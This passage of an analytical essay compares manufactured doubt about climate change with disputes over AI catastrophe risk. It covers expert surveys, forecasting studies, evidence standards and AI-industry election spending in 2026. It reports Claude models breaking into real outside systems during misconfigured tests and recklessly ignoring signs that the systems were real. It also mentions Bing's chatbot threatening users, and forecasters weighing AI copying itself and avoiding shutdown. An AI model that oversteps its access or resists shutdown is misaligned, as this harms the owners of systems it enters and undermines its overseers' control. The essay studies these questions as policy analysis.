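| United States, repeal of the endangerment finding, 2026 | Incidental to the stated grounds, unknown for the political decision |

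In 1992 there was still much sincere doubt about whether humans had caused the warming so far, and the campaigns were only about three years old. The US government could have refused binding cuts based on the scientific journals alone. The Clinton administration began supporting binding limits soon after the IPCC reported a human influence, so doubt had probably been holding it back. But much of that doubt was also sincere, and the companies were responsible only for what they added to it.

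The conditions the Senate set in 1997 for a climate treaty are the clearest American case in which doubt made little difference, because senators who accepted the science voted for them along with those who did not. Its role is less clear in Bush's 2001 withdrawal from Kyoto. He gave economic reasons, but he had also questioned what was causing the warming, and if he had been sure of the danger, he might have tried to renegotiate the treaty before abandoning it.

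Doubt is more likely to have affected the outcome of the Waxman-Markey bill. By 2009 the IPCC was more than 90% sure that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, so members of Congress who still questioned it had much less support from the evidence. But even a small influence could have mattered, because the bill would have failed in the House if four of the representatives who voted for it had voted against it. The effect of doubt is still an inference, because Meng and Rode's estimate of 13 percentage points covers every kind of lobbying.

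None of these cases supports the claim that doubt was necessary for governments to put competitiveness first. Europe's tax failed even though the Commission accepted the danger, and Byrd opposed Kyoto even though he thought humans were probably warming the planet. Meng and Rode's model gives Waxman-Markey a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying.

The claim that doubt helped is more plausible for the United States over the whole period than for any single decision. Suppose a government faces four independent decisions on emissions limits and has an 80% chance of refusing each. It then has a 41% chance of refusing all four. If doubt raises the chance of each refusal to 90%, the chance of four refusals rises to 66%. The real decisions were not independent, since the Senate's vote in 1997 influenced Bush in 2001, and nobody has measured how much doubt changed the odds. But an effect too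 small to detect in any one decision could still have made three decades of refusal a good deal more likely.

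## Are estimates of AI risk contested in the way climate attribution was?

Experts disagree about the danger from AI far more widely than climate scientists disagreed about warming in 1990. Climate scientists were sure then that adding carbon dioxide to the air would warm the planet, but they disagreed about how much it would warm and whether the warming had begun. AI researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction range from 0% to 100%.

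### What the surveys asked

The best-known estimates come from an October 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts questioned people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 participants. Most of them saw one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

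| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* noted that headlines reduced these answers to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

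The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave higher answers on average. The means differed by 3.2 percentage points, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time between random groups of this size, so the wording probably changed the answers. Grace and colleagues accept that framing matters, and cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked.

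Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that those who didn't respond held different views, and found no differences large enough to matter much. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader attributes the survey's poor reputation among critics to misunderstandings.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for a probability, because doing so treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 and asked what one thing most worried them about AI. Existential risk was named by 3%, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation.

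The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. But a lobbyist can make researchers sound unconcerned by quoting only the 3%, and a campaigner can make them sound terrified by quoting only the 16% mean.

### The newest estimates

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

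"Catastrophic" here meant any of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses (which a single bad hurricane can cause), or comparable damage to things like democracy. The 95% confidence interval for the highest figure is 16.9% to 26.4%. That range shows how precisely the study measured the experts' average opinion, not how close that average is to the truth.

The experts also put competition between AI developers or states among the five most serious risks, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe. They thought pragmatic, cost-effective precautions would reduce this to about 7%. A government that rejects restraint in order to stay competitive would therefore be accepting more of the competition that these experts consider a danger in itself.

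The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, used a much stricter definition in May and June 2026. It asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's answer depends heavily on how fast AI advances.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
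|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2030, even the higher of these figures is about a twentieth of the 21.5% in the Delphi study. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions, since 10% of the world's population is more than 800 million people.

Estimates differ less for smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an outstanding forecasting record, said 70%, and members of the public said 35%.

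### Why the forecasters disagree

In 2022 the institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another about threats to humanity, but few changed their minds. At the end, the median AI expert estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%.

The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, calls and written debate in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

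The participants understood one another, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed that powerful AI was coming. Both groups put the chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about what would happen next:

- how soon AI would far surpass humans in every field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
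- how hard it would be for even a very advanced AI to kill everyone
- how well society would respond to the danger

The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The groups were much closer in their estimates of the chance that AI would cause some severe harm within the next thousand years, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

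The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of this kind and distrusted the long chains of theoretical argument that the worried group took more seriously.

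The choice of participants exaggerates the split, because the institute recruited people who already disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the worried experts. Many members of that movement consider AI a grave threat.

Some of the 2022 predictions can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But across all 38 questions with known answers, people who had predicted well were no more or less worried about long-term risks than people who had predicted badly, so the results do not discredit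 the sceptics.

Lack of knowledge may explain some of the scepticism. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts who knew least about basic AI safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the concepts may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

### An event without precedent

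Climate scientists could settle their dispute by checking the patterns their models predicted against measurements, but an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI can't be tested this way. Smaller events may raise or lower the estimate, but the only observation that would confirm it would come too late to be useful. The mean answer to AI Impacts' first survey question about this risk was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the median was 5% in both years.

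Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe have more in common with Weitzman's very rough estimate of a 1% chance of more than 20°C of warming than with climate attribution. Both concern extreme outcomes outside all human experience. But Weitzman could start from published studies of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, while AI forecasters have no equivalent theory of how advanced AI will behave.

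In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but there are none. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, but there isn't one. The third is to rely on judgement, which produces answers that differ by a factor of 100 or more.

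A good track record doesn't make the last method reliable, because it hardly tests judgement about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same, except that it says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so its forecast for a one-in-a-million event is 10,000 times too high. This error affects only one event in a hundred and is always smaller than a percentage point. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that the first forecaster scores better.

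They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes those people a better justification than a guess.

In reply, Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus and used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute, pointed out in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who refuse to give a number but call the risk "negligible" are still making a forecast, only a vaguer one. Numbers also let readers see how opinion responds to news. Metaculus users put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

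That example shows that a crowd can forecast an unusual war a few weeks ahead, but the objection is about very rare events decades away. If nobody can estimate the probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, then sceptics can't know that it is low enough to ignore either.

For some policies, the dispute may matter less than it seems. If the catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, the sceptics' 0.12% implies roughly 400,000 expected deaths among the 340 million or so Americans alone. A government could justify spending heavily to prevent that many deaths, and many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. However, the *p* in the decision rule is the chance that restraint averts the damage, so a government that accepted the 0.12% could still refuse to act if it thought restraint would fail.

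### Attributing harm that has already happened

Researchers estimate the risk from large asteroids partly by counting thousands of small impacts. They might one day use smaller AI incidents to estimate the risk of larger ones, if investigators can establish what caused them. Two cases from 2026 show how much their ability to do so can vary.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems on four occasions during cybersecurity tests. According to its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and recklessly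 continued.

Nobody disputes which models were involved in the incidents, but how to divide the responsibility is still an open question. The models could not have reached the outside systems if the configuration had been correct, and the same mistake might have done no harm if the models had been more cautious. The fraction of attributable risk is therefore close to 1 for both causes, just as several oil companies can each have a fraction close to 1 for the same heatwave. This means opponents of regulation can call the incidents a configuration error, supporters can call them reckless behaviour by AI, and both can be telling the truth.

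Anthropic was investigating its own products, which is a reason for outsiders to check its work. But a company that wanted to play down the danger could have blamed only the configuration error. The incidents are also closer than theoretical arguments to the demonstrations the sceptical forecasters wanted, although the models were pursuing tasks people had set them.

The second case began on 11 November with a week of technology failures that affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault also caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused the Microsoft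 outage.

In the language of climate science, people had detected something unusual but could not attribute it to AI. AI may still have contributed indirectly. It has found many software flaws, organisations are hurrying to fix them, and hurried fixes can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on such a fix. If he is right, AI contributed to one failure by helping to make software safer, which is not what people usually mean by AI risk. If campaigners had blamed AI for the whole cluster, they would have had no evidence, and opponents could have used the mistake against better-founded warnings.

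### How much evidence should a government require?

Some politicians and researchers argue that governments should limit AI only in response to well-established harms. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that this standard can prevent the evidence from appearing. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. A law could require such reports, but if legislators won't pass it until they have strong evidence of harm, that evidence stays inside the companies.

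Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence leans towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. They compare calls for more proof to the campaigns over tobacco and fossil fuels. To show how similar the language is, they print three unattributed quotations. One is from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, one is from members of Congress who opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and one is from Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

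The resemblance shows that the argument is useful to an industry facing regulation, but the argument could still be right. Singer was writing in the same year that the IPCC itself thought the warming so far might be largely natural.

One of Casper and colleagues' main targets is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. It said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found that it did not disclose five of the 17 authors' ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta. A later version said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming those affiliations. Readers needed that information to judge the advice, as voters did to judge the oil industry's cost estimates.

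The two sides disagree less on substance than the argument suggests. The 2024 article reserved its high standard for highly committal policies and called for testing, monitoring and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues mainly object that the article was too vague about what regulators should do.

Bommasani's later work is more specific. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) responds to Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 request for advice on AI policy. (This is Scott Singer, not Fred.) It counts predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm. It recommends whistleblower protection, outside testing and a system for reporting harmful incidents, but takes no position on any particular bill. Li Fei-Fei, one of the five with company ties, was one of the project's three leaders.

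The California report draws lessons from the history of tobacco and energy, and concludes that governments should use an industry's expertise but also be able to check its safety claims independently. It calls this approach "trust but verify". Exxon's early projections show why simulations should count as evidence, because a government that accepted only observed harm would have had to ignore them.

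The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by experts from many countries led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on weak evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prepare.

The decision rule offers a partial solution, because the evidence needed to justify a policy depends on its cost. Suppose a strict limit on AI development would avert damage of 100 at a total cost of 50, including losses to rivals. It is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.5. A reporting requirement that costs 2 and would avert only a tenth of the damage is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.2, and it may also produce the evidence needed to decide on the strict limit. A government can therefore demand strong evidence for the limit and accept much weaker evidence for the reporting requirement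 without being inconsistent.

### Sincere doubt and its uses

Much of the doubt about AI catastrophe appears to be sincere. The sceptical forecasters spent a median of 80 hours on the question, could explain the opposing case and barely changed their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are about method, and anyone can check them. Doubt that AI can cause serious harm at all is harder to defend, since even superforecasters think AI will more likely than not cause a disaster by 2050 that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion.

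Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the AI industry, has argued this, and Nick Clegg made a similar case when he was a senior executive at Meta. They had very different interests, so we can't infer anyone's motive from the argument alone. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence for one premise of the argument, that talk of extinction has increased investment in AI. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the increase. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI.

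Sincere disagreement is still easy to exploit. The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model needed honest results that happened to support the wrong conclusion, and estimates of AI risk between 0% and 70% provide them. A company that opposed limits could quote real experts who put the risk near zero, without paying or misquoting them. It could also ask for proof that AI has already caused mass deaths, which no one can give when the warning is about the future.

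People can also exaggerate how much experts agree. Kauk asked 241 AI language models the first AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. These answers probably reflect what people have written, including the published surveys. Someone who asks several models may conclude that experts have settled on about 10%.

As climate measurements improved, the respectable reasons for doubting that humans were causing the warming gradually disappeared. There may never be comparable evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, so doubt about it could remain both sincere and politically useful for much longer.

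## Do AI companies pay for doubt, or warn of the danger themselves?

Doubt about AI risk would help any company that wanted to avoid regulation, but that doesn't mean companies are paying for it. AI companies and their investors fund research, advise regulators and spend heavily on elections. Much of their political money has gone to fighting or supporting regulation, and some of the largest sums have come from people who say AI could be catastrophic.

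### What Baum expected in 2018

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies risks to civilisation, examined whether companies might use doubt about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) the way the tobacco industry used doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. He called scepticism politicised when people express it publicly for some purpose other than understanding the subject better.

Baum found little manufactured doubt about AI risk at the time. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most of the debate was courteous. Some computer scientists may have played down superintelligence to protect their field, which had lost funding in the 1970s after grand predictions failed. Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had also expressed scepticism. But only two of 45 projects to build AI with general intelligence dismissed the risks.

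Baum thought that companies would be most likely to promote doubt if regulation threatened their profits, and that several features of AI would make such a campaign unusually effective. The table compares these conditions with the situation in 2026.

| Condition | In 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulation threatens profits | Yes. New York has its own AI safety law, and investors fund candidates who favour lighter rules |
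| Companies can afford a campaign | Yes. The largest political network and its affiliates raised more than $140 million |
| Industry leaders oppose regulation | Some do, while others pay for campaigns in favour of it |
| Respected sceptics already exist | Yes, and many have no obvious ties to companies |
| Evidence can't soon settle the question | Yes |
| Many of the experts work for the companies | Yes, but some of them are warning about the danger |
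| Companies own media that can influence the public | Yes, in the case of Google and Meta |

Most of the conditions hold, but the industry is divided about regulation. Schmidt, one of the two sceptical executives, has also changed his position. Swoboda and colleagues note that by 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

Baum also foresaw that instead of spreading doubt, a company might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation. Some polluters similarly advertise their care for the environment.

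### Research funding

A company can influence research without telling academics what to conclude. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can find researchers whose honest work already suits it, then give them money and data that help them become prominent. (Cailin O'Connor also helped build the model in which a propagandist misleads officials with honest results.) A company can also fund sound research into other causes of a harm associated with its products, as Coca-Cola did with studies of the link between obesity and lack of exercise.

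Choices of method can have a similar effect. In a joint study of the 2020 US election, Meta and academic researchers found that people who stayed off its platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The *p*-value was 0.015 before they corrected for testing many outcomes and 0.076 after, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so they judged the effect not significant. In an earlier study of benefits to users' well-being, Meta had used a cutoff of 0.1, which the election result would have passed. Either cutoff is defensible on its own, but using a strict one for harms and a lenient one for benefits will make a product look better than it is.

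Researchers don't always disclose who paid them. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who received its grants or fellowships, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. These figures don't give a rate of non-disclosure, because one counts people and the other counts papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that researchers often fail to disclose their ties because they consider them unimportant.

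This evidence is mainly about social media, not AI catastrophe. In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' influence on academic research with the tobacco industry's. Such work can show that academics depend on the industry, but showing manufactured doubt would also require evidence that companies chose those academics to prevent regulation. A company that expected a catastrophe could use the same methods to promote researchers who agreed with it.

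Companies' control of information may matter more than their grants. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare it to only oil companies having data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. Scientists at technology companies usually sign confidentiality agreements and need permission to publish. Swoboda and colleagues report that in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements kept employees from alerting the authorities to safety risks.

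### Evidence given to regulators

US agencies must invite public comments on proposed rules and consider them before deciding. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision by submitting more technical material than anyone else can. If AI companies were doing this, their comments should contain unusually large amounts of evidence.

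Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on 2,664 comments about AI from 40 dockets, the public files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. The researchers left out mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, adjusting for length because longer comments cite more sources. The first column of figures below applies their estimates to a comment of typical length.

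| Commenter | Sources cited | Research articles cited, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 times |

In public comments of the same length, businesses cited less than half as many sources as universities and civil society groups. They also cited websites about six times as often as research articles. This counts against the idea that companies use these comments to overwhelm regulators with evidence.

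Trade associations, however, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, and government sources at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations may be dividing the work. The oil industry also relied on its trade association to commission and promote cost estimates.

Businesses were not unusually likely to cite themselves either. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work, including ten businesses, 13 civil society groups and nine universities. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities.

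The study measured citations, so it would have missed valuable information that a company gave an agency without citing a source, such as a description of unpublished tests of its own product. The researchers also didn't examine how commenters used their sources, so the figures can't show whether anyone was casting doubt on AI risk. And companies have other ways to reach officials, including private lobbying and testimony to Congress.

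### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns?

Much of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money directly to candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026). The network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

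Its main opponent, Public First, supports stricter rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million, and the company specified that its own donations could not go towards elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. However, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the nonprofit had transferred nearly $10 million to a super PAC that backed candidates. Even if none of that came from Anthropic, a large gift for other purposes can free a group's remaining money for elections.

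A third set of groups, which Gage calls AI populists, cares more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. Two of them, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, draw on technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. They want to make the AI industry's money a liability for any politician who accepts it.

### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals cover different groups and periods. According to *About This Tracker*, Transformer uses federal filings to follow a selected list of political committees with known ties to the AI industry. The writer Molly White runs another count, Tech Influence Watch.

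| Amount | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Gage, from Transformer's tracker | Spending for or against federal candidates by AI-focused super PACs, up to 6 November |
| $79 million | Stan, from Tech Influence Watch | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First only, in primary elections |
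| More than $140 million | Axios | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised by April, whether or not they had spent it |

The first two figures probably differ because they cover different committees. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a much larger total of $250 million, but $170 million of that came from the cryptocurrency industry. The remaining $80 million or so is close to Stan's figure.

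Of Transformer's total, the industry side spent $27.9 million and the safety and populist groups together spent $44.4 million. These figures measure spending, so they are compatible with Axios' report in July that safety groups were far behind in fundraising. Leading the Future ended the election with more than $20 million unspent. The balance also changed during the year. An early count by Transformer had the industry side ahead, by $8.15 million to $3.56 million, but by late June the safety side led by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

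Much of that change came from one Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him.

These totals leave out most of what nonprofits spend on advocacy. In May, The Nation (2026) reported that one new Republican-focused nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, had pledged $100 million.

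### What the money achieved

Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against it. Elsewhere, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, with two still to be decided, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A group can achieve such a record by backing likely winners. White found that the main cryptocurrency network's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

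In November, Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races that Gage lists. Public First's Democratic candidates won, but most of its Republican candidates lost. All ten candidates the populists targeted lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so they might have lost anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

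The industry side's $27.9 million is about twice what the Global Climate Coalition and its allies committed to their 1997 campaign against Kyoto, or about the same after adjusting for inflation. The money may have had influence despite its poor results, because a member of Congress who has watched a network spend $8 million against a politician who wrote an AI law may decide not to write one.

### Opposing regulation and denying risk

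In the decision rule, a campaign can lower *p* by denying the risk, raise *c* by warning of costs, or raise *L* by warning of losses to rivals. The fossil-fuel companies did all three.

According to Gage, Leading the Future argues that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should replace state laws. The promise of abundance makes people think they would give up more by restraining AI, and the reference to China makes them expect to lose more to rivals. Funding these arguments is paying to oppose regulation rather than to deny risk, because a voter who thinks AI is very dangerous could still accept both.

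Voters often saw neither argument. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI super PACs with names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC ran advertisements that didn't mention AI. Those two belong to the Public First network, so the safety side has also obscured its purpose.

Technology companies still use doubt to defend some of their products. Kayser-Bril (2026) reports in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in a lawsuit over addictive design in March 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame the platforms. Their argument is close to the tobacco industry's, but it concerns a harm that plaintiffs say has already happened.

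There could also be campaigns of doubt that nobody has found. Journalists published Exxon's internal documents in 2015, more than 30 years after the company's staff wrote many of them. No comparable document from an AI company had become public by 2026, but given how long Exxon's took to surface, this is weak evidence that none exists.

### Are the warnings themselves a strategy?

Some critics accuse AI companies of promoting fear instead of doubt. Kayser-Bril, of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that executives talk about the end of civilisation to make present harms seem small and to suggest that only they can control their creations. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) adds that alarm can justify more investment and rules that protect established companies. Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff have argued that predictions of an AI takeover distract from the concentration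 of economic and computing power, according to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025).

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing and behaviour. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. European governments were then negotiating the AI Act, which dealt with documented problems such as discrimination. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. She also praised American companies' voluntary rules, and later pushed to weaken the act.

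Hypocrisy could explain why the executives have not stopped, but so could free-riding. A company may want everyone to pause and still refuse to pause alone, because its rivals would overtake it. The events in Brussels fit Kayser-Bril's account but don't show that the warnings caused the change in policy. Kayser-Bril offers no internal document in which a company states that its warnings were meant to influence policy, and thinks executives more likely saw how well the story worked than planned it together. The case against Exxon is stronger because a 1988 memo proposed to emphasize uncertainty.

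The warnings are also older than the companies' supposed strategy, though executives may have exploited them. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that would rapidly make themselves more intelligent, and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the danger.

Swoboda and colleagues broke the accusation into premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases investment, lets executives dominate the debate, focuses public discussion on the future, and turns legislators towards future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

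They found no evidence that such talk had caused the rise in investment. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they were also prominent in debates over tobacco and energy, where they played risks down. Companies still respond to present harms that hurt their reputations. In 2024 Google withdrew an image generator after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. That year California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the accusation were true.

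Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. A regulator worried about bias might prioritize cleaning AI training data, which might do little to prevent a takeover. But a rule requiring companies to test their systems could help with both problems.

An experiment by Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim on individuals. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Institutions, which the experiment didn't test, might behave differently because legislatures have limited time and funders have limited budgets.

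The claim that companies want rules that hurt smaller rivals is more plausible in principle. If a safety law cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of its revenue, while one with $50 million would pay 10%. The large company might welcome the law even if it doubted the danger. But a law that applied only to the largest developers would put them at a disadvantage, so a company's sincerity is easier to judge from the details of the rules it supports than from its warnings.

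Leading the Future also says that regulation protects established companies, so some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same argument as its largest investors. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies went beyond warnings and asked for a slowdown. That would be an unlikely way to attract investment, although a company risks little by requesting limits it expects the government to refuse.

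### A divided industry

The fossil-fuel industry divided gradually. BP was the first to leave the Global Climate Coalition, seven years after its founding. The AI industry was already divided when it began to spend heavily on elections, since Public First appeared within months of Leading the Future. Even OpenAI is divided. Its chief executive signed the 2023 warning about extinction, while its president helps fund the campaign for lighter rules. The two positions are compatible, because a person can fear AI and still think state laws are a bad way to control it.

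White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic had said it made its first $20 million gift because it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily, according to WYSU (2026). Both explanations could be true, since a company that markets itself as careful benefits when voters worry about safety, and its staff may share that worry.

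Money on both sides doesn't guarantee a balanced result. Companies that expected to gain from the Waxman-Markey climate bill outspent those that expected to lose, but the second group's money had more effect per dollar. Nobody has made a similar estimate for AI.

The division also gives opponents of restraint an argument the oil industry never had. By saying that the warnings come from companies with something to sell, they can persuade people to discount the danger without disputing the evidence for it. This lowers *p* in the decision rule, just as an attack on the science would.

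## How have US politicians joined doubt about AI risk to the race with China?

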